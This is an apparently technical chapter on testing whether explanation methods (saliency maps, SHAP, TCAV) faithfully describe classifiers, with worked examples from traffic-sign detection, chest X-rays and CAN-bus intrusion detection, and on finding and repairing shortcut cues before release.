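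The second dataset, CarDS, comes from a commercial electric car and contains different attacks, such as network scans and a replaced rear-camera stream. An X-SPUR model trained separately on this car's normal traffic reached 0.9923, whereas a reimplementation of AERO reached only 0.6239. AERO relies on features that an expert has to choose for each network, so this is good evidence for learning directly from the packets. Because X-SPUR was trained separately for this car, the result doesn't show whether a detector trained on one car would work in another.

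### When to prefer a readable classifier

Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. A project can do this without a law requiring it. For wheel-speed faults, engineers could write a temporal-logic rule, train a shapelet classifier and a deep network, and count each one's missed faults and false alarms on drives not used to develop any of them. They should train the network several times, because X-SPUR's results varied more between random seeds than they differed from AERO's.

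If the readable classifier does about as well as the network, there is little reason to use the network. If the network catches faults that the rule misses, engineers can look for the feature the rule lacks, such as the ripple, add it, and compare the two again. The network is justified if it still catches faults that the rule misses and those faults could hurt someone. With camera images the network will usually stay ahead, because nobody can write a rule that recognizes pedestrians from pixels. Prototypes or concepts may still be useful for images, but they need the same tests as a saliency map.

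A readable decision can still be wrong about the cause. The rule for a dead sensor also fires if a cable has broken or an attacker is sending zeros, so a mechanic who trusts the label may replace a working sensor. X-SPUR measures how unusual a field is, and harmless traffic can be unusual too. It wrongly flagged 0.81% of normal windows on TOW-IDS. At the dataset's average of 1,973 windows a second, that would be about 16 false flags a second, although most came in clusters from two video streams.

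The network can even assign high surprisal to a genuine message instead of the attacker's. Suppose it has learned that a counter rises by one with each message, and the last genuine value was 7. An attacker imitating the sender sends an 8, which matches the network's prediction. When the genuine 8 arrives a moment later, it looks like a repeat and gets the high surprisal. The explanation correctly identifies the counter, but in the genuine message.

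## Testing whether an explanation matches the classifier

Saliency maps, prototypes and surprisal scores can all misdescribe a classifier, and researchers have proposed many ways to check them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They too warn that nobody can tell by looking at a map whether the map or the model is at fault.

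It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a method that fails them doesn't need the others.

### Randomise the weights

If a map depends on what a network learned in training, erasing that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this. The engineer computes a map, replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, and computes the map again. The engineer then repeats this with the last two layers, then the last three, until no trained weights remain. A rank correlation compares each new map with the original. It is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

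In their experiments, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Those maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes and needs no training. Guided backpropagation also narrowly beat D-RISE in the pointing game on driving pictures. An outline of a car puts the brightest pixel inside the car's box whether or not the network has learned anything about cars.

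Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, whatever the weights are. The signs of the scores did change, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. It stayed high when the signs were ignored. Whoever runs the test should therefore compare the maps in the form that readers will see.

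In a second version of the test, the engineer trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues took memorisation to mean more than 95% accuracy on the training data. The copy can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from the original's. This version requires training a network again, so it is better to run the version that randomises the weights first.

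Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that the map depends on the weights. The map could still be wrong, or even noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, and therefore its gradients noisier.

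Failing the test can also be misleading, because the result depends on the pictures and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes an experiment with pictures that each contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those for an untrained network. In a photograph of a single bird, the maps for trained and untrained networks may look similar because there is little to highlight except the bird.

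For a vehicle, this means running the test on the actual classifier with pictures that contain several objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both versions of the test to object detectors, so the pictures don't need to be cropped to individual signs. If the map of a street scene looks the same after the detector's weights are randomized, it should not be used to debug the detector, even if the method works well on other pictures.

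### Repeat the explanation

An explanation method that uses random masks should give nearly the same result with different masks. To check this, the engineer reruns it with several random seeds and counts how many of the top-ranked parts recur. Some will recur by chance. If the wheel-speed recording has 30 slices and each run reports its top five, two unrelated rankings share $5 \times 5 / 30 \approx 0.8$ slices on average. Sharing four slices is therefore good evidence that the runs agree, but sharing one is about what chance would produce.

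Grad-CAM and integrated gradients usually involve no chance, so running them again on the same input just returns the same map. Here the engineer has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as adding noise too weak to affect the class score. A measure called average sensitivity compares the maps before and after:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert E(x+\varepsilon_n) - E(x)\rVert$$

Here $E(x)$ is the map for input $x$, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the $n$th small random change. The explanation is also worth repeating with a different reasonable baseline, which often changes the map more than a new seed does.

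A stable map can still be wrong. Guided backpropagation gives the same map every time, and in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments it did so even for a network that had learned nothing. The broccoli example showed that an unstable map isn't necessarily wrong. The engineer should also record the class score for each noisy copy, because if the score varies as much as the map does, the instability is probably in the classifier.

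### Delete and insert parts

Deletion hides the parts of an input from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and records the class score after each step. Insertion starts with everything hidden and restores the parts in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. The usual summary is the area under the curve of class score against the share of parts hidden or restored, from 0 to 1.

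The table shows the scores for deleting the four regions of the speed limit sign image in three orders. A is the digits, B is the rim, C is the sky and D is the pole.

| Order of deletion | None deleted | One | Two | Three | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.725 |

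Each step contributes the average of the scores before and after it, times its width of one quarter. For the first row, this gives

$$\frac{0.65 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1}{4} = 0.275$$

A random order averages 0.5 for this sign, so a method has to beat that. Inserting the regions in the order A, B, C, D gives 0.725, the same score as deleting them in the order D, C, B, A. In practice, the two tests can disagree because software often blacks out deleted regions but inserts regions into a blurred copy of the image.

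The area depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the parts of the image. An explanation that gives the rim a hundredth of the digits' importance still gets the best possible area, 0.275, although the true ratio is three to five. Ranking the rim above the digits raises the area by only 0.05. Areas also can't be compared between classifiers. The best possible area is 0.2 for a classifier that needs both the digits and the rim, and 0.4 for one that can use either one alone, so the less robust classifier would get the better score.

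A more basic problem is that deletion creates pictures unlike any in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

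A low area under the deletion curve may mean that the explanation found the important pixels or that removing them produced an especially strange picture. Deleting scattered dots probably disturbs a network more than deleting one solid patch of the same total size. This may partly explain why guided backpropagation, whose maps consist of scattered dots, does well on deletion. A simple control is to delete random regions with the same size and shape as the highlighted ones. If the classifier's score falls just as far, the test gives no evidence that the highlighted regions matter more than random ones.

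### Retrain after deleting

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method they were evaluating, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The faster accuracy fell as more pixels were replaced, the better the method's ranking. They repeated each training run five times and compared the results with those for a random ranking and an edge detector.

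They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until three quarters of the features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking on photographs. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of each picture, clearly beat it.

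ROAR takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, at five levels of pixel removal, on three datasets. They trained five networks for each of the 270 combinations, or 1,350 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to test eight methods on small images but skipped ImageNet because of the number of training runs required.

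The bigger drawback for a safety assessment is that ROAR tests a different network from the one in the car. Suppose a stop-sign detector depends on a white line, and the map correctly highlights it. Once the line is removed from the training pictures, a new detector will learn to use the sign instead and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the correct map as a bad one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when two features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. This problem applies to shortcuts because they carry the same information as the real cue in the training data.

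Maps can also get higher ROAR scores without containing any more information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raised the scores by processing finished maps without using the network or the data again. They traced the effect to ROAR scoring blurry maps higher, and found the same pattern in ROAD, a variant of the test.

ROAR is therefore more useful to researchers comparing methods than to someone who has to defend one explanation. For a single classifier, it is more practical to keep the network unchanged, use realistic-looking replacements, and include the random-region control. Developers can also train the production classifier on partly hidden inputs from the start, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. This takes one training run instead of hundreds, but the explanation then has to describe that classifier, not an earlier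 one.

### Check each class separately

Deletion tests on time series have another weakness, which Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found by looking at each class separately. They used the degradation score, which deletes readings in both directions and averages the gap between the two curves:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least important first}} - q_i^{\text{most important first}}\big)$$

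Here $q_i$ is the class score after $i$ deletions, and $m$ is the number of deletions. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a random ranking averages about 0. For the sign, the result is $0.725 - 0.275 = 0.45$.

The team tested five attribution methods on four public datasets, including two sets of engine-noise recordings called FordA and FordB. On FordA, occlusion scored 0.205 on average with one network when zeros replaced the deleted readings. This respectable-looking average came almost entirely from one class, which scored about 0.41, while the other scored about zero. The replacements that gave the best averages often gave the largest differences between classes.

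This is likely because the classifier associates the replacement value with one of the classes. With zeros as replacements, even a perfect explanation of "locked" would score near zero.

Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the average:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\big|$$

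With two classes of equal size and $\alpha = 1$, this is the score of the worse class. Reporting both scores is clearer, especially if faults are rare. If 990 normal recordings score 0.4 and 10 faulty ones score 0, the average is 0.396, which hides that the test gave no support to any explanation of a fault.

The replacement value also needs to be chosen before anyone sees the results, because otherwise a supplier could pick the value that gives the best score. In one study that tried constants from −2 to 2, the best choice varied with the dataset, the network and the attribution method.

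### Plant a cue

Engineers can avoid some of these doubts by training a classifier to rely on a known feature, as in the D-RISE test with coloured dots. For example, they can train a detector on stop signs that all have a small sticker, then confirm that it reports a stop sign when the sticker is on an empty wall. An explanation of that detection should highlight the sticker.

A second detector, trained on pictures in which the sticker appears at random, serves as a control. Its maps should not highlight the sticker. Without this control, a method that highlights any small, bright object would pass the test. The pictures with a digit and a shape serve the same purpose, because the correct explanation of the same picture differs between networks.

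The pointing game can score a planted-cue test, with the cue as the target. A stricter version, the energy pointing game, measures the share of the map's total that falls on the cue. If the digits and rim of the speed limit sign count as the target, the correct attribution scores 100%. RISE, with values of 0.70, 0.57, 0.37 and 0.37, scores only 63%, although it passes the ordinary pointing game because its brightest spot is on the digits. Either score is evidence of faithfulness when the target is a planted cue rather than a box drawn round an object, because the engineers have confirmed that the classifier uses the cue.

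Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use a test that requires no new training. They arrange four photographs in a square, two from the class in question and two from other classes, and measure what share of the positive attribution falls on the two from the class. An attribution map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 50%. The test assumes that only pictures of a class contain evidence for it, which is doubtful for street scenes. If the classifier uses white lines as evidence for the class and a picture from another class contains one, a faithful map will score lower for highlighting it.

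They also check whether the test itself is consistent, with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much the ranking of explanation methods varies from picture to picture, and $D_e$ is the variation expected by chance. If alpha is close to 1, the ranking will probably hold for new pictures. If it is close to 0, the ranking depends on which pictures the engineer picked.

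In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared a planted-cue test with deletion on time series. They made eight artificial datasets of series with 150 readings each, and hid a pattern such as a pulse or a wave in the noise. The two classes differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was. They trained two networks on each dataset and explained the networks' decisions with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

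The two tests produced conflicting results. Explanations scored better on overlap with the planted pattern when that pattern was stronger or longer in seven of the eight datasets, but they scored better on deletion when it was weaker or shorter in six. The correlation between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a good result on one test was a poor predictor of the result on the other.

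Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion tests may not reveal whether an attribution finds the right place. Their planted ground truth is also debatable, because they marked the whole pattern as the correct answer but acknowledge that a network may need only part of it, such as the step where the level changes. When the classes differ in pattern length, the plain noise after a short pattern is part of the evidence that it is short. A faithful map could highlight that noise and score lower as a result. Planting a cue in only one of the two classes gives a clearer correct answer for that class.

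*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) provides datasets, including artificial data from Ismail and colleagues, along with trained models and measures for evaluating explanations of time-series classifiers. Höllig and colleagues tested 11 explanation methods and concluded that robustness and reliability need improvement, particularly for data with several signals, which includes nearly all vehicle data. The tool is convenient for a first comparison, but few of the available measures were designed for time series. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) found 52 measures in the software it reviews, of which only two were developed specifically for this kind of data.

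A planted cue tests the method on a classifier built for the purpose, and real shortcuts are often harder to find than a sticker. An engineer has little reason to trust a method to find the white line if it misses the sticker. Even a method that finds the sticker still has to be tested on the real detector.

### Ask people to use it

When a person will act on an explanation, the last test is whether it helps with the task. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology to judge an image classifier from its saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 classes, they saw three pictures with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the classifier would get right. They then predicted whether it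 would classify six more pictures correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Grad-CAM maps led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two kinds. For single pictures, only the advantage over LIME was significant. These gains are small, and random guessing would get about 50% of predictions wrong. The experiment had no group without maps, so we can't tell from it whether any of them helped. Participants trusted all three kinds about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so asking which map they liked would not have identified the most useful one.

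A different method, guided backpropagation, came first on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion and the energy pointing game. But it failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, so an engineer who looked only at deletion would have chosen maps that may depend very little on what the network has learned.

Kares and colleagues also looked at whether people made better estimates when a map's scores were better. Estimates were better when guided backpropagation or LIME maps had a lower deletion area, and when a higher share of the Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation map fell inside the object's box. For several other measures, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people made better estimates with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, although stability is considered desirable. These results come from 21 separate analyses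 of only 12 classes, so some may be due to chance. The team doubts that mathematical scores can replace user studies.

User studies can't replace the other tests, because an unfaithful explanation can also help people, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example. A useful study for the wheel-speed classifier would give engineers real alarms and ask them whether the cause was a faulty sensor or a locked wheel. One group would see the attributions, another random attributions, and a third none. Some of the alarms should be wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. If the attributions help only when the classifier is right, they may be encouraging people to agree with it.

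### What attributions cannot settle

An attribution can pass all these tests and still not answer someone's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Their question was how the classifier's output changes when one feature changes within some range around its current value.

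Suppose, for example, that a classifier's score depends only on the brightness of a lamp. The score is 0.1 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.6 at the actual brightness of 0.6. Both methods attribute the difference, 0.5, to the lamp. The attribution is the same whether the score is rising, level or falling around the actual brightness, so a positive attribution doesn't mean that a brighter lamp would raise the score. If the score were 0.1 at both points, the attribution would be zero, even if the slightest change in brightness altered the class.

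The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
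- The model could be any member of a family rich enough to combine whatever behaviour the user is asking about inside the range with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks qualify.

Under these assumptions, one can keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bend it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Call the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly reporting its absence the specificity, each for the least favourable model. Then

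$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. A rule that always detects a dependence on the white line would, for some detector that ignores the line, always report a dependence there too.

This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding features the network ignored. On images, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better. But each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, which rarely matters much, so the methods may do better when the features are whole signs or pedestrians.

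*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports scoring larger parts. It proves a different impossibility result, that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed, and it criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not suggesting a way forward.

The paper suggests deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, an engineer can test whether the score depends on the lamp by trying 20 brightness levels and comparing the scores. The theorem also does not rule out the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes, or attributions for models simple enough to be described by them, such as linear models. In a safety argument, an attribution can suggest what to test, but the claim itself should rest on the direct test.

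### A minimum test record

A supplier who submits an explanation as evidence should submit the test results with it. People can manipulate explanations, so the supplier must also provide enough information for the assessor to rerun a sample of the tests. The test that randomises the weights requires access to the network. If the supplier refuses to hand the network over, the assessor can watch the supplier run that test.

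| Entry | What to record | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and set-up | The claim in one sentence; versions of the classifier and software; method, baseline and seeds; how the team chose the test inputs | The team chose inputs after seeing their maps |
| Random weights | Similarity to the original map after randomising each further layer | The map looks the same with all weights random |
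| Repetition | Overlap of the top-ranked parts across seeds, weak noise and at least two baselines | Overlap near chance, with no second sufficient region to explain it |
| Deletion and insertion | Full curves for each class, with at least two replacements fixed in advance and random regions as a control | No better than the random regions for the class in the claim |
| Planted cue | Share of the map on the cue, for a classifier that uses it and one that doesn't | The method misses the cue, or highlights it in both |
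| Use by people, if anyone will act on the explanation | Errors and time with real, random and no explanations, separately for cases the classifier got wrong | No improvement, or more errors when the classifier is wrong |
| Direct test of the claim | Changes made to the input, number of inputs tried, and every input that contradicted the claim | More contradictions than the requirement allows |

The requirement determines how many inputs the direct test needs. Suppose the detection must remain in at least 98% of frames when the white line is replaced. If the true rate were only 98%, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent frames would be $0.98^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 149$. The supplier therefore needs at least 149 frames with no failures to support the requirement with 95% confidence, and more if any frame fails. Neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, so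 the 149 should come from different places and drives.

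## Finding and repairing false cues before release

The direct test of a claim covers only a shortcut that someone already suspects. Before release, engineers also have time to search for others by looking at many decisions together:

1. Explain several hundred decisions, including wrong ones.
2. Group the explanations that look alike, and check the small groups too.
3. Write down a hypothesis for each odd group, such as "the detector reports a stop sign because of the white line".
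4. Change that cue and nothing else, then rerun the classifier.
5. If the decisions change, repair the data, the inputs or the training.
6. Test the repaired classifier on data without the cue, and again on the original test data to see what the repair cost.

### Grouping the explanations

An engineer who looks through 500 saliency maps may well miss a pattern that occurs in 30 of them, and averaging the maps would hide it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps automatically, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy computes a map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and links each one to those most similar to it. It then finds groups with many links inside them and few to other maps. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links suggest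 how many groups there are, because each completely separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero.

For one classifier, some groups of "horse" maps highlighted a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the team removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. The test pictures came from the same collection, so they had the tag too.

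SpRAy compares maps position by position, which suits a tag that is always in the same place. A white line may be to the left of one sign and below another, so the maps that highlight it could end up in different groups. Cropping every picture around the sign first should help.

Engineers can group network attacks in a similar way. In their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, Tian and Wang (2026) trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress and reproduce normal CAN traffic. For each feature of an attack message, they calculated the share of normal messages that the autoencoder had reproduced less accurately. A share of 0.002 means the feature is very unusual. They then clustered the attack messages by the negative logarithms of these shares.

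At best, the clusters scored 0.43 for matching the true attack types, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering the raw features scored 0.34. In the result the team examined most closely, one cluster contained only messages that flooded the bus, and another was 96% fuzzing (random messages an attacker sends to see what happens). A third mixed nearly all the replayed messages with most of the spoofed ones. The team chose these settings partly by comparing the clusters with the true labels, which an engineer facing unknown attacks wouldn't have.

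### Testing a named concept

Once an engineer suspects a cue, they can test whether a whole class depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The engineer collects pictures that contain the concept, here a white line, and random pictures for comparison. The software records the activity $f_l(x)$ that each picture $x$ produces in layer $l$ of the network, and trains a linear classifier on this activity to separate the two sets. The direction $v_C$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary then represents "more white line".

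If $h_k$ is the score for class $k$ as a function of the activity in that layer, the sensitivity to concept $C$ is the slope of the score in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of the pictures of class $k$, $X_k$, for which this slope is positive:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C, \qquad \text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If the slope is positive for 180 of 200 stop-sign pictures, the score is 0.9. Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even a meaningless one. The team therefore repeats the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discards concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the size of the slopes, so 0.9 could mean the line has a tiny effect on nearly every picture.

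The choice of comparison pictures also matters. If the white-line pictures all show streets and the random ones show kitchens and dogs, the direction may represent streets rather than white lines. A better comparison is between street pictures and copies with the line painted out. Kim and colleagues offer a similar option that compares two related concepts directly.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from pictures with captions written on them. The proportion of wrong captions varied between versions of the training data. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed whether it had learned to rely on the image or the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed closely with the results. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge which cue mattered more were right only 52% of the time, and they were about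 as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. It would be risky to rely on such maps alone to rule out a false cue such as a white line.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

A medical case shows how much a false cue can inflate test results. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

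A network could easily learn this cue. The team trained one to identify the source of each image, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal token that technicians place there. A pneumonia network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

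The team then resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common in both sources. The new network did about as well on the Indiana images as on its own test images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one source as in the other, results improved on images from the two sources but not on the Indiana images. This is good evidence that the network had used an image's source to predict pneumonia, and the repair didn't require anyone to find every mark that revealed the source. For the stop-sign detector, the equivalent would be to make white lines as common in images without a stop sign as in images with one.

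### Payload patterns in attack data

Tian and Wang's main experiments follow nearly the whole procedure on CAN traffic. The model is a plain neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For each message, it receives the raw identifier and payload (the data bytes), and statistics about recent traffic. These include the number of messages, the gaps between them, the number of bits that change from one payload to the next, and the entropy, or variety, of the payloads and identifiers. The statistics cover several time windows, some as short as 0.002 seconds. Each input has a plain meaning, so an attribution to it is easy to interpret.

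The network was trained separately on two datasets recorded in real cars. On CAN-MIRGU, it sorts messages into five classes: benign, denial of service (flooding the bus), fuzzing, spoofing and replay. On can-train-and-test, it only distinguishes attacks from benign messages, but that dataset has separate test sets for vehicles and attacks that weren't in the training data. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

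| Test data | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|
| CAN-MIRGU, denial of service | 0.999 |
| CAN-MIRGU, fuzzing | 0.911 |
| can-train-and-test, known vehicle, known attacks | 0.716 |
| can-train-and-test, known vehicle, new attacks | 0.276 |
| can-train-and-test, new vehicle, known or new attacks | 0 |

A flood should be recognisable from the number of messages, whatever they contain. On CAN-MIRGU, however, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all gave the top rank to payload entropy over the shortest period and ranked the number of messages third or lower. This happened because every flooding message in the dataset contained the same eight 0xFF bytes, which made the entropy drop sharply. An attacker could avoid this cue by filling the messages with random bytes.

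All three methods picked the same feature, which is some evidence that it matters to the network, because SHAP's ten highest-ranked features overlapped by only 40% between runs. The methods disagreed more about fuzzing. LIME ranked payload entropy first, and the network treated low entropy as a sign of fuzzing, although random payloads would normally raise entropy. Most bytes in the dataset's fuzzing messages were 0xFF.

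The team also used Trustee, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a classifier. The tree first split messages by whether the last payload byte was high, since only flooding and fuzzing messages used 0xFF there. It matched the network's output on 97.6% of messages. However, benign messages make up 98.5% of the test set, so if the team measured agreement on that mix, a tree that always output "benign" would have matched the network more often.

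Two spoofing attacks in can-train-and-test came close to a controlled test of the cue. Both targeted the same identifier and sent each fake message right after a genuine one, but their payloads differed. The network perfectly detected the attack whose payload was almost all zeros and completely missed the other. An engineer could finish the test by swapping the payloads, recalculating the statistics and checking whether the results swap too.

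In another attack, which faked the engine speed, the network relied on a real cue that responded too slowly. The attacker kept sending the same payload, so unusually few bits changed between payloads. The network used the average number of changed bits, which took several messages to fall. In the thesis's example, the network missed the first three fake messages and caught the fourth.

A payload cue can be valid. Tian and Wang point out that a byte may hold the speed or gear that an attacker wants to fake, in which case the detector should use it. The cue is a shortcut when it depends on a value that the dataset's creators happened to choose.

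### Penalising the forbidden inputs

For the repair, Tian and Wang used a method called "right for the right reasons", which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017. It adds a penalty to training whenever the score responds to an input that the engineer has forbidden. The version in the thesis is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert A \odot \nabla_x z_t(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification error (cross-entropy), and $z_t$ is the score for the target class before softmax. The mask $A$ has a 1 for every forbidden input and a 0 for every permitted one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The thesis's background chapter defines the mask the other way round, which would penalise the permitted inputs. The description of the experiment has it right.)

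Suppose the score has a slope of 2 for payload entropy, which is forbidden, and 3 for the number of messages, which is permitted. The penalty counts only the forbidden input, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is $0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.4$. Training can reduce it to 0.1 by halving the slope for entropy. Like a gradient map, the penalty misses inputs whose effect on the score has flattened out.

On CAN-MIRGU, the team forbade every input except message counts and the gaps between messages, then continued training the network. Accuracy stayed at about 99%. Among the ten features with the highest SHAP importance, the forbidden ones accounted for 21% of total importance before the repair and 12% after it.

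Measured by the plain gradient, the forbidden inputs' share stayed at about 53%, although the penalty acts on exactly these gradients. Tian and Wang attribute this to the gradients' sensitivity to noise. Another possibility is that the gradients for forbidden and permitted inputs shrank together, which would lower the penalty without changing the shares. Reporting the gradients' absolute sizes would show whether they did.

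### What the repair gained and cost

The harder test used the can-train-and-test dataset. All the flooding messages in its training data had payloads of zeros. One test file from a different vehicle contained a flood with non-zero payloads, and the network detected none of it. Tian and Wang then continued training on the zero-payload floods while penalising the payload features.

| | New flood, before | New flood, after | Original test set, before | Original test set, after |
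|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack messages detected | 0% | 100% | 94.1% | 87.6% |
| Benign messages flagged | 0% | 20.8% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Precision for attacks | 0 | 0.445 | 0.968 | 0.942 |
| F1 for attacks | 0 | 0.616 | 0.954 | 0.908 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

F1 on the new flood rose from 0 to 0.616, a real gain, since flagging every message would have given only 0.25. But more than half of the flagged messages were benign. The network flagged hardly any benign messages on the original test set, so the false alarms are probably specific to this file. The unfamiliar vehicle may have caused them, or they may be benign messages sent during the flood, when message counts are high for benign and attack messages alike. The second explanation would be much less of a problem, because the detector would still be right that an attack was under way. Plotting the false alarms over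 time would show which explanation is correct.

On the original test set, the share of missed attack messages more than doubles, from 5.9% to 12.4%. The thesis describes the loss as slight, but that is true only of overall accuracy, which falls by 0.1 percentage points. Because the network has one score for all attacks, a penalty meant for floods also affects how it detects spoofing, where the payload may be a legitimate cue. A separate flood detector that receives only counts and gaps would avoid this conflict.

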